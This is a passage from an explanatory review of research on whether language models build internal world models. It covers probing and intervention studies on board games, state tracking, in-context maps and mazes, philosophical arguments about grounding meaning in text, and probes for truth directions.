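The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A network that sees only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long history, so it needs the acceleration. Liu and colleagues trained networks with short and long histories and probed them for force and for the shape of the orbit:

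| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long history was closer to Kepler's approach, and the one with the short history was closer to Newton's. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore mean choosing the one that represents force less well.

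The remedy would not work directly on the original data. Liu and colleagues kept the star's mass constant, so position alone determines the acceleration. If the mass varies, two positions are not enough to work out the acceleration. The short-step formula also fails when observations are six months apart, since Mercury completes about two orbits in that time. Limiting the model to two positions also builds in much of what makes the law Newtonian. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

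### States that allow the same next moves

A network that doesn't generalise by the true state may use a coarser version that is good enough for the next prediction. On the five-position line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, while each end allows only two. Vafa and colleagues suspected that networks group states that allow the same moves, so they calculated one separation score for pairs of states with the same allowed next moves and another for pairs whose allowed moves differ.

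In Othello, their transformer scored 0.46 on different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on boards whose legal moves differed. All five designs they tested showed a gap in the same direction, both in Othello and on the line. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the board, the boards it got wrong often still had exactly the right legal moves.

Similarity between the states may account for part of the gap. On the line, pairs among the three middle positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, and all other pairs 2.3, so a network that tends to confuse neighbouring positions would produce the same pattern. For Othello, the weaker training signal that Rofin and colleagues found for tiles irrelevant to the next move provides independent support.

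Despite this grouping, the network may still have a good deal of usable information about the rest of the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their Othello transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for a copy with no earlier training on Othello. Earlier training did not improve either score on the inductive bias probe, however. The probe attaches arbitrary labels to whole boards, so a low score shows only that the network doesn't rely on the exact board when it learns those labels.

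### How the prediction task shapes the state

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a task where researchers can calculate exactly what information a perfect predictor needs. A walker takes 20 random steps on a grid and must finish at a set point. Its position and the number of steps left determine the probability of each move. For example, a walker six steps east of its finish with 12 steps left goes west with probability 56%, north or south with 19% each, and east with 6%. The researchers trained small transformers on three versions of the task, with one finish, two possible finishes, or obstacles.

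In all three versions, the attention part of the first layer computed the walker's average movement by giving all earlier moves roughly equal weight. For example, three moves east and one west average to half a step east per move. The network also encodes the number of moves, and four moves at that average put the walker two steps east. The average movement and the number of moves accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations at this point in the network. Different versions of the task produced nearly the same geometry, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 among the best-trained networks.

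Later layers reshaped this common map to fit each version's next-move probabilities. Similarity between the network with one finish and a one-layer network with obstacles fell from 0.82 after attention to 0.43 after the MLP. So the geometry resembles the grid early in the network and the next-move probabilities near the output.

The version with obstacles also shows that the network does not always group states with identical next-move probabilities. At three positions, the walker could only go north or south, with the same probabilities, but the probabilities of its later moves differed. The network still kept these positions apart after attention. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but mixed position and time with other information in their activations, so the prediction task alone does not determine how a network arranges its state. This evidence also comes from probes without interventions,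 and the researchers did not test the networks on unfamiliar grids or longer walks.

### From small models to language models

These experiments suggest that even very accurate predictions don't show that a language model has learned the underlying laws. Networks with almost the same accuracy can differ in what they encode and how they generalise, so researchers have to test for the state and the rule separately.

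Language models may still be able to learn laws. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, while a language model's training text includes Newton's law, along with explanations and worked problems. Training on text also rewards a model for preparing for words beyond the next one. When Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on children's stories and stopped errors on later words from influencing the activations at earlier ones, prediction loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29.

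Training on many domains may also lead to more general representations. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) studied Walrus, a large model trained on many kinds of physical simulation. It found directions in the model's activations for phenomena such as diffusion, and directions taken from one physical system could steer predictions for others. Walrus's representations therefore seem to carry over between systems, though it is not a language model.

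Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's path and ten force values, without saying what the values measured. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. More recent tests let models experiment, so they measure how well a model can find a law by reasoning, not whether training has already put the law in its weights.

In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), models release particles in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, then submit an explanation and a program that predicts the motion. Claude Opus 4.7 got both right in half of the worlds within five attempts. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error but succeeded in only 36% of the worlds. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and adjust the numbers in it instead of reconsidering the law itself.

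*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a harder test, in which 12 models explored simulated rooms without being told that a law of physics might be different. GPT-6-Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of runs, and in 28.6% when it was given a clue and knew what to look for. None of the other 11 models ever identified a law and also supported it with adequate experiments. GPT-6-Astra's reports nearly always matched what it had observed, but they often did not state the full rule. In one room, it established that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

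## Do models use the situation they represent when they answer?

A model can learn the positions of cities and the laws of physics during training, but when a prompt describes a situation that exists nowhere else, the model has to work out the facts from the text. Language models represent parts of such situations, and editing these representations can change what the models write. However, the representations are often incomplete, and a model can have one without using it to answer a question.

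Take a short story: "A coin is in the red box. Mia moves it to the blue box. Tom swaps the contents of the blue and green boxes." The coin is now in the green box, although no sentence mentions the coin and the green box together. Working this out is called state tracking. The obvious method is to update a record after every sentence:

new state = update(old state, next sentence)

A reader could also wait until somebody asks about the coin and then go back through the story. Both methods give the right answer, so researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it uses either.

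### Beakers and keys

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for such a record in the language models BART and T5. They first trained the models further on texts about two small worlds. In Alchemy, people drain, pour and mix coloured liquids in seven beakers. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms with chests, keys and doors. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the chest is then empty, even if the text doesn't say so. The table shows how often a linear probe recovered all the facts about one object, and how often it recovered all the facts about the whole situation.

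| Facts read from | Alchemy: one beaker | Alchemy: whole state | TextWorld: one object or pair | TextWorld: whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5 without the further training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

T5 clearly encodes some of the changes, though unreliably, and most of this ability comes from its original training on ordinary text. The probe's accuracy was 75.5% per beaker, but it got all seven beakers right only about 14% of the time, which is roughly what independent errors would produce (0.755⁷ ≈ 14%).

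To test whether the models use their record of the situation, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts with the same starting description. The first text then emptied the first beaker, and the second text emptied the second beaker. In the activations from the first text, they replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75.4% of the instructions that T5 then generated were consistent with both being empty. Without the replacement, the figures were 37.9% for the first text and 29.1% for the second. This is good evidence that the model uses the record, at least for a simple change.

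The result doesn't carry over directly to current chatbots. BART and T5 read the whole text in both directions before they write, so the activations at "the second beaker has two green" can reflect an instruction that comes later. Most current language models read only from left to right, so later sentences can't change the activations at "a coin is in the red box". Any updated record has to be in the activations at later words.

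### Tracking without a running record

Othello-GPT and other transformers have too few layers to update a record one change at a time through a long sequence. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied how models get around this limit. Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict the order of three or five objects after up to 100 rearrangements, as in a shell game.

Many of the models learned to combine the moves in groups. Two rearrangements in a row amount to one larger rearrangement, so a model can work out the effect of moves 1 and 2 and the effect of moves 3 and 4 at the same time, then combine the results. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered:

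effect of the last 2ˡ moves = effect of the earlier half, followed by effect of the later half

where l is the number of layers used. Seven layers are enough for 100 moves, because 2⁷ = 128.

Other models combined grouping with a shortcut. Any rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and knowing whether the total is even or odd rules out half of the possible final orders (three of the six, with three objects). These models computed whether the total was even or odd in early layers and used grouping to work out the rest. They usually generalised less well to longer sequences than models that used grouping alone. The order of the training examples could determine which method a model learned.

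Li, Guo and Andreas inferred these methods from probes and from patching activations between sequences. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation. In the grouping method, the middle layers hold the combined effects of consecutive moves, not the arrangement of the objects after each move. A probe for the current arrangement could therefore fail at a layer where the model has already done much of the computation needed to find it. But these models were trained specifically on rearrangements, and it is unclear whether models use the same methods on ordinary text.

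In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested existing language models on English descriptions of seven boxes. A typical prompt lists what each box contains, adds sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes at the last word predicted whether an object mentioned in the prompt was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in scored below 30% (chance is about 12%).

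So the model had gathered the contents of the box in the question, but the probes found little sign of a record of all seven boxes. They also found no sequence of earlier and later states from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts in parallel once it reaches the question.

This method works less well for removals. The models mark a removed object with a tag that makes them less likely to name it, whichever box the question is about. This should cause errors if, for example, someone takes a jar out of one box and later puts a jar in another. Tang and colleagues confirmed several kinds of such errors, and cancelling the tag partly fixed them.

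Models can nevertheless follow stories well. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (August 2026) found that accuracy on natural narratives improves with scale and that large enough models do better than people. It also suggests that some earlier tests underestimated small models because they were hard in other ways. Training models to follow instructions improved their answers to explicit questions about the story but not their implicit tracking, which suggests the underlying ability was already there. Poor answers therefore don't always mean a model has failed to follow the situation.

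### A map that goes unused

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied cases in which a model has information but doesn't use it. They placed common, unrelated words at random on a grid, such as a four-by-four one. The model saw only a long walk across the grid, written as a list in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The words' usual meanings didn't reveal the layout, so the model had to infer it from the walk.

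Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, generally picked up the layout. As the walk got longer, words that were close on the grid came to have similar activations. But a network without a map it can navigate by would produce a similar pattern if it mixed some of each word's neighbours into that word's activations.

When the models had to continue the walk immediately, they reliably chose a word adjacent to the last one. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the reply and the layout was just as clear in the activations. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if it is readable but plays no causal role in the response.

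In the harder task, the prompt followed the walk with pairs of words that fit a rule, such as the second word being two rows below the first. The model had to complete a new pair using the same rule. The open models got about 40% right on the 4×4 grid. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some scored over 75%, so learning the rule from the examples wasn't their only difficulty.

Even 40% is not far above what a model could score by guessing. When the rule is one step down, picking a random neighbour is right 33% of the time. The two-step rule allows only eight pairs on this grid, which together use each of the 16 words once. The six example pairs and the first word of the new pair account for 13 words, so a model could guess among the remaining three and also score 33%.

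Lepori and colleagues also tested four commercial models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which could reason in writing before they answered. These did better than the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Their main difficulty was therefore either working out the layout or using it. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because the models' activations aren't public.

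### What worked demonstrations change

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) found that adding solved puzzles to the prompt improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. Each solved puzzle contained a walk, examples of the rule "two steps to the right" and a correct answer. The words were names of fruits, and every solved puzzle put them in different positions, so the model couldn't copy the layout.

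In three Qwen3 models, a probe could identify which fruits were neighbours about as well with no demonstrations as with 32, so the demonstrations had not given the models a better map. But they changed where in the activations the map was encoded, and the models attended relatively more to the walk when they answered. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help models use a map they already have. They compare this with evidence that models can represent whether a statement is true without saying so.

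Elimination, a simpler strategy than using the layout, explains much of the improvement. On the 4×4 grid, the demonstrations can teach a model to rule out the 13 fruits that have already appeared in the question. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about the layout, the Qwen3 models did almost as well. But elimination can't explain all of the improvement, because when models chose one of the three remaining fruits, they were right more often than the 33% expected from guessing. Shuffling the walk made a clear difference in more capable commercial models. GPT-6.1-Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, got more than 80% right with 32 demonstrations, even though it was instructed to answer without explanation. So a recent model can use a layout of this kind if the prompt includes demonstrations.

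The interventions are harder to interpret. Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that encoded the map and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions of the same size. They ran 15 tests across three Qwen3 models and five layouts. The table gives the average fall in the log probability of the right answer.

| Directions erased | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
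| Map | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Random | 0.176 | 0.062 |

The difference in damage between erasing the map and making random edits shifted in the predicted direction in all 15 tests, significantly in 12. But the shift came from the random edits, which did much less damage with demonstrations than without them, while erasing the map did no more. On a second measure, the relative fall in the answer's probability, erasing the map did tend to hurt more with demonstrations. The interventions therefore suggest some use of the map, but the evidence is much weaker than for the board in Othello-GPT.

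### Pulleys and mazes

Other studies look only at answers. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) asked models to estimate the mechanical advantage of pulley systems described in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams. Mechanical advantage is the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The true values ran from 1 to 5, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o were right 23% to 26% of the time.

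Their estimates tended to rise with the true value, mainly because the models gave higher estimates for systems with more pulleys. This rule of thumb is sensible but fails when a pulley only changes the direction of the rope. To test whether the models represented how the parts were connected, Robertson and Wolff asked them to choose between a working system and a useless one. The models scored an F1 of 0.8 when the useless system's parts were scattered at random, but 0.46, no better than guessing, when its parts were connected without transferring force to the weight. The models may have recognised the scattered systems from their untidy coordinates, without representing how the rope connected the parts. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what models of late 2026 can do.

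In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the same mazes in two text formats. One format listed every pair of connected cells, and the other showed the maze as rows of characters marking walls and open paths. The table shows the percentage of 5×5 mazes each model solved, with 50 mazes per score.

| Model | List, direct answer | Drawn grid, direct answer | List, reasoning first | Drawn grid, reasoning first |
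|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 34 | 86 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 16 | 74 | 30 |

When Gemini reasoned before answering, it solved 78% to 86% of mazes up to 7×7 when they were given as lists, but only 16% to 34% when they were drawn as grids. When it answered directly, it did better on 5×5 mazes drawn as grids than on those given as lists. GPT-5-mini scored about the same in both formats. So the effect of the format depends on the model and on whether the prompt asks for reasoning.

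A gap between formats is evidence about how a model uses what it reads. Suppose that Gemini turned every maze into an internal map and planned its route on the map. Then

P(right route) = P(right map) × P(right route, given the right map)

Gemini solved 86% of the 5×5 lists. If it does this by forming a map and planning from it, it must plan successfully at least 86% of the time when the map is right. It solved only 34% of the drawn grids. If it planned equally well for those, it formed the right map for only 34% to 40% of them. So Gemini either often fails to form the right map from a drawn grid or plans less well after reading one.

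The gap doesn't show that Gemini has no map of the drawn mazes. It may have trouble working out which characters are next to each other, or it may form a correct map and fail to use it when writing the route. A model can also have an accurate map but track its position on it incorrectly, as in the Manhattan model. Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models may encode a maze's structure without using it consistently, and cite earlier work that found causal world models in transformers trained on mazes.

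Gemini's high score on lists also doesn't show that it has an internal map. When Li, Zhu and colleagues asked it to compare distances in mazes given as lists, it wrote out a systematic search, following the connections outwards from a starting cell. A model that solves a maze this way can use its written reasoning to keep track of the cells it has reached, and it only needs to look up the next connection in the list.

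## Can text alone connect a model's internal states to the world?

So far, researchers have matched models' internal states with boards, streets and coordinates, but the models mostly had access only to tokens. A direction in Llama-2's activations may line up with latitude, but it could represent latitude itself or only a pattern in how people write about places. The answer depends on what makes an internal state about something. On one well-developed account, a model trained only on text could represent the world, but experiments haven't yet shown that any model trained on ordinary text does.

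### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that text alone isn't enough. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

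The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how the building went. The octopus can't connect "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it sends the kind of reply B used to give to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

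The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two things from examples of only one of them.

They conclude that a model trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

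The third premise combines two claims. The first, about information, is that text doesn't contain enough to work out how things in the world are related. The second, about reference, is that even a learner that had worked out all the relations would have nothing to connect its states to actual coconuts.

The experiments count heavily against the claim about information. Word associations contain a lot of information about geography, and Othello-GPT recovered a board that never appeared in its input. It also handled new games without memorising them and without any contact with a board. This counts against Bender and Koller's argument that, without meaning, the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies because people always have new things to say.

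Current chatbots also give sensible advice about the bear emergency, whereas GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried it. This improvement isn't a clean test of the argument, because current chatbots have learned from human feedback and often from images, as well as from text. None of these results affects the claim about reference.

Bender and Koller's own example of computer code shows how hard it is to find text that is "only form". They imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some of Java's meaning from the tests, but only if a developer had equipped it to recognise them. That condition seems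 unnecessary, because working out what a program returns already helps a model predict the expected value in a test.

### Structure that a system exploits

The main reply to the claim about reference starts from maps. A map can stand for a city because the relations between points on the map match the relations between places. In general, an internal structure corresponds to an external one if there is a way of pairing each state x with a thing f(x) so that

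x and y are related inside the model ⇔ f(x) and f(y) are related in the world

Such matches are too easy to find. Suppose three states lie at 0, 1 and 3 along some direction in a model's activations. Their spacing matches three railway stations with gaps of 10 km and 20 km between them just as well as it matches three monarchs who came to the throne at intervals of 10 and 20 years. Shea (2014) therefore argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that a match helps to determine what a state represents only if the system uses that match.

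*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) is the most thorough application of this idea to text-only models. A rat's place cells illustrate what it means to exploit a match. Each cell is most active when the rat is in one particular location, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path. If these models are right, the match between the cells' connections and the layout of the places helps explain why the rat reaches its goal.

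Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations between its states. Slight differences in neurons' colour might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they represent nothing. Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between a frog's neural states might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that wouldn't help the frog do anything.

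There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on models that name capital cities. Adding a vector taken from the step between "Poland" and "Warsaw" pushed the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The edits to Othello-GPT's board and to the taxi's position in the Manhattan model worked more reliably, but they changed single states, and Williams's condition concerns relations between states. Nobody has shown that the Manhattan model looks up where a street leads before it chooses a turn.

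### What counts as success for a language model?

The second condition is harder to apply because it requires deciding what a language model's task is. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams identifies a system's task by looking at what shaped its behaviour. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past, but the habit survived because those things were usually food, so the frog fails when it catches something inedible. The first stage of a language model's training does not penalise false but likely continuations. Later, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. If those people prefer accurate answers, accuracy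 has helped to shape the model. Williams concludes that a model with only the first stage of training has the task of predicting text, while one trained on human feedback can have the task of giving true answers.

This contrast is probably overstated. Raters who hadn't heard that the capital had moved to Kraków would also reward "Warsaw". Raters' beliefs usually follow the facts, but so do the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text, most of whom wrote "Warsaw" because it was the capital. Human feedback does add people who are trying to reward accuracy, but the facts still affect it only through what those people believe.

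A model whose only task is to predict text could also use internal states that match the world as an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start with the real capitals and then change them. Or it might get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" through word associations, without that step.

Williams proposes an experiment to tell these apart. It needs cases where the facts and the word associations differ, as with Australia, which writers may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers would edit one layer so that its geometry fitted either the real capitals or the word associations more closely. The edit that improved performance more would show which match the model uses.

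Chen and colleagues came close to this test when they pushed a model's activations for a city towards or away from its true coordinates. Williams points out two gaps in the experiment. Chen and colleagues scored the model on whether it named the right country, but it had trained only on prediction, so the relevant score was the probability it gave the text. They also didn't make a comparable edit to how well the activations matched word associations. The second gap matters more, because static embeddings show that word associations already carry much of the same information.

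### Reaching the world through writers

Another reply to the octopus argument is that text is itself an effect of the world. People write that Oslo is in Norway because it is, and training adjusts the model to what they write:

world → people → text → model

Most people know of Napoleon through a similar chain, and nobody concludes that they can't refer to him. The comparison is imperfect because those people have met other humans and seen hats and horses, while a text-only model has no direct experience of anything.

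Williams considers an indirect connection, in which a model's states correlate with the word "coconut", which in turn correlates with coconuts. But people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This problem is less serious for lasting facts, such as the location of Oslo, on which most writers agree.

Some definitions of representation and understanding would exclude text-only models. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, requires that signals from the thing itself can activate a structural representation, and the word "Oslo" typed by a user is at best a very indirect signal from Oslo. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad goes further in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*. He compares language models to dictionaries and argues that understanding requires a system that can interact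 with the things its words refer to, as a robot could. On that view, no probe or intervention could show that a text-only model understands.

The usual reply to the argument from writers is that the model gets a record of what people write, not of the world. Bishop and Cowley (2026) defend a version of this reply in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*. They draw on the linguist Roy Harris, who held that words have no fixed meanings and that people create meaning afresh in each situation. In their view, a collection of text is an archive of past communication, and a language model learns the archive's statistical structure.

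A model of what people write can contain a model of what they write about. Othello-GPT learned from an archive of moves, and it represents the board because the board determines which moves can come next. The rules of Othello completely determine which moves are legal, whereas writers make mistakes, lie and invent stories, so the argument works best for subjects on which text follows the facts closely. Where most writers share an error, a model of the world and a model of what people write would give different answers, so cases like Sydney and Canberra help tell the two apart.

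### Barenholtz: relations and nothing else

Barenholtz, whose static-embedding experiments challenged the evidence for maps in Llama-2, has also written two essays on what language models imply about language and the brain. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, Barenholtz imagines that archaeologists find tablets in an unknown script and that an algorithm can predict the right side of each tablet from the left. Even with that algorithm, we would still want to know what the symbols mean. Barenholtz argues that to a language model, each word is only a point defined by its position relative to other words, with "No meaning stored inside."

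The magazine's summary of Barenholtz's *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality* states more bluntly that a language model stores no facts and no model of the world. The essay also questions whether people have such a model. If the senses supply enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could act on that information directly, without building a model. Barenholtz quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that "the world is its own best model".

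A defender of structural representation can accept that words are only points in a web of relations, since relations are what a map preserves. But the model must also use the match between its relations and the world's. Zhang and colleagues' theorem suggests that a system might build a stand-in for the world because, with enough tasks, recovering the hidden state once can be simpler than computing every answer directly from the data. A text-only model may have another reason to build one, since it can't look at the world when it needs to. It can look back at its prompt, however, and CodeLlama did roughly this when it gathered a box's contents only once it reached the question. So Barenholtz's suggestion fits some of the evidence on how models follow a described situation, but not Othello-GPT, which represents the whole board well enough that editing the representation changes its moves.

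In the research paper, Barenholtz makes a narrower claim than the magazine's summary and leaves causal evidence, such as the Othello interventions, out of scope. The experiments support that claim much better than they support a flat denial.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, also deny that language models form beliefs or models of the world. They describe language models as random walks on a graph of linguistic transitions. But a system can fit that description and still contain a model of the world. A conventional chess program that printed its moves with some randomness would also trace a walk through sequences of symbols, although it stores the board explicitly.

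### Marcus: no stable record

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defined a world model as a lasting, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things. Alan Turing's chess program from the late 1940s had one, because it updated a board after every move. Marcus argues that language models don't, and that this explains many of their errors. ChatGPT called the American actor Harry Shearer British, although his birthplace is on the first page of his Wikipedia article. It also explained correctly that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game.

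Marcus's argument is about whether a system keeps a stable record of the world, not whether it has direct contact with the world. Marcus counts a database of addresses as a world model even though it has no sensory input, and a robot with cameras could still fail to keep a stable record. Experiments on state tracking therefore bear directly on Marcus's position, while evidence about reference doesn't affect it.

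Some of these results support Marcus. Tang and colleagues found little sign of a running record of all seven boxes, and an adversary could force illegal moves from every chess model that Balogh and Jelasity trained. However, an illegal move doesn't prove that a model has no internal board. The Manhattan model contained an accurate map and still took illegal turns when its signal for the taxi's position became too weak. It could update its record, but the record wasn't stable enough.

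Marcus wrote that Othello was the only solid evidence he had seen of a generative AI system reliably maintaining and using a full model of even modest complexity. Karvonen's chess models had already provided some more evidence in 2024, and the reanalysis of the Manhattan model has since added to it. Each of these networks was trained on one narrow task, so Marcus's claim remains more plausible for general language models. The chatbot errors come from models of 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about models of late 2026.

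In a note, Marcus cites Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, who argue that language models can faithfully encode a few simple propositions but can't faithfully decode them. Marcus expects encoding to fail too as the propositions become more numerous and complex. If the errors come from decoding, better encoding wouldn't fix them, because the model still wouldn't use the encoded information properly.

### Models that learn from more than text

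Many current systems also learn from images, tool use or acting in an environment, so the octopus argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or records of successful interaction. Training that runs a model's code and rewards correct results also goes beyond the text-only premise, because the results don't depend on anyone's opinion.

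Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to indicate which words go with which picture. They argue that without that information, the model couldn't say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. But a learner might be able to match words to pictures without labelled examples if the relations between words resembled the relations between pictures closely enough. Programs had already begun to translate between languages after training on separate, unmatched texts. Bender and Koller acknowledge that high accuracy from such programs would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest it might instead show that good translation doesn't require understanding.

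Learning from cameras or tools doesn't guarantee that a particular internal state represents a particular thing. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break a request for help with a spilled drink into steps such as finding a sponge. To show that one of its states represents the sponge, researchers would need to find that the state changes when somebody moves the sponge and that altering the state sends the robot to the wrong place.

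## Do a model's internal states show whether its statement is true?

A simple probe can often tell true statements from false ones by reading a language model's activations. It is harder to say what the probe has found, because true statements tend to have other things in common. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago as an example. Obama was born in Honolulu, but the name often appears near "Chicago" in text, so a model may process the claim much as it processes a fact. Four properties are easy to confuse in such cases:

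| Property | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Truth | Whether the statement matches the facts |
| Plausibility | Whether it resembles what people write or believe |
| Familiarity | Whether the model learned strong associations with its subject |
| Confidence | Whether the model gives the answer a high probability |

If the four are correlated in a probe's training examples, the probe can score well by detecting any of them. The evidence so far best supports the view that probes detect familiarity and confidence. They come closest to detecting truth itself on simple facts, and are much less reliable on false claims about familiar subjects.

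### Computing a truth direction

A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. The simplest way to find one is to run a model on labelled statements, record the activations at the last token, and subtract one average from the other:

d = average activation on true statements − average activation on false statements

score of a new statement = d · (its activation − midpoint of the two averages)

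The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The probe classifies a statement as true if its score is positive.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. "Paris is in France" produces (3, 1) and "Cairo is in Egypt" produces (1, 1), so the true statements average (2, 1). "Paris is in Egypt" produces (−1, −1) and "Cairo is in France" produces (−3, −1), so the false statements average (−2, −1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (4, 2), and the midpoint between them is (0, 0). If "Rome is in Italy" produces (2, 1), its score is 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10, which is positive, so the probe correctly classifies it as true.

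Now suppose "Rome is not in Italy" produces (2, −1). Its score is 4 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 6, so the probe also classifies this false statement as true. In this toy model, the first activation records whether the city belongs to the country, and the second records whether the whole sentence is true. The two always agreed in the training examples because none contained "not", and the probe gave more weight to the one that differed more between true and false examples.

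### The first probes and the problem of negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network with three hidden layers to classify statements as true or false from the activations of OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains that they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth so that it couldn't rely on facts about one topic. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements.

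Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), had tried to build negation into the search and do without labels. They wrote two versions of each question, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". They then looked for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities p(yes) and p(no) and minimises

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

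The first term penalises contradictions, such as giving both answers a high probability. The second penalises a probe that always gives both answers a probability of 50%. Burns and colleagues also removed the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions, so that the probe couldn't rely on which word was there.

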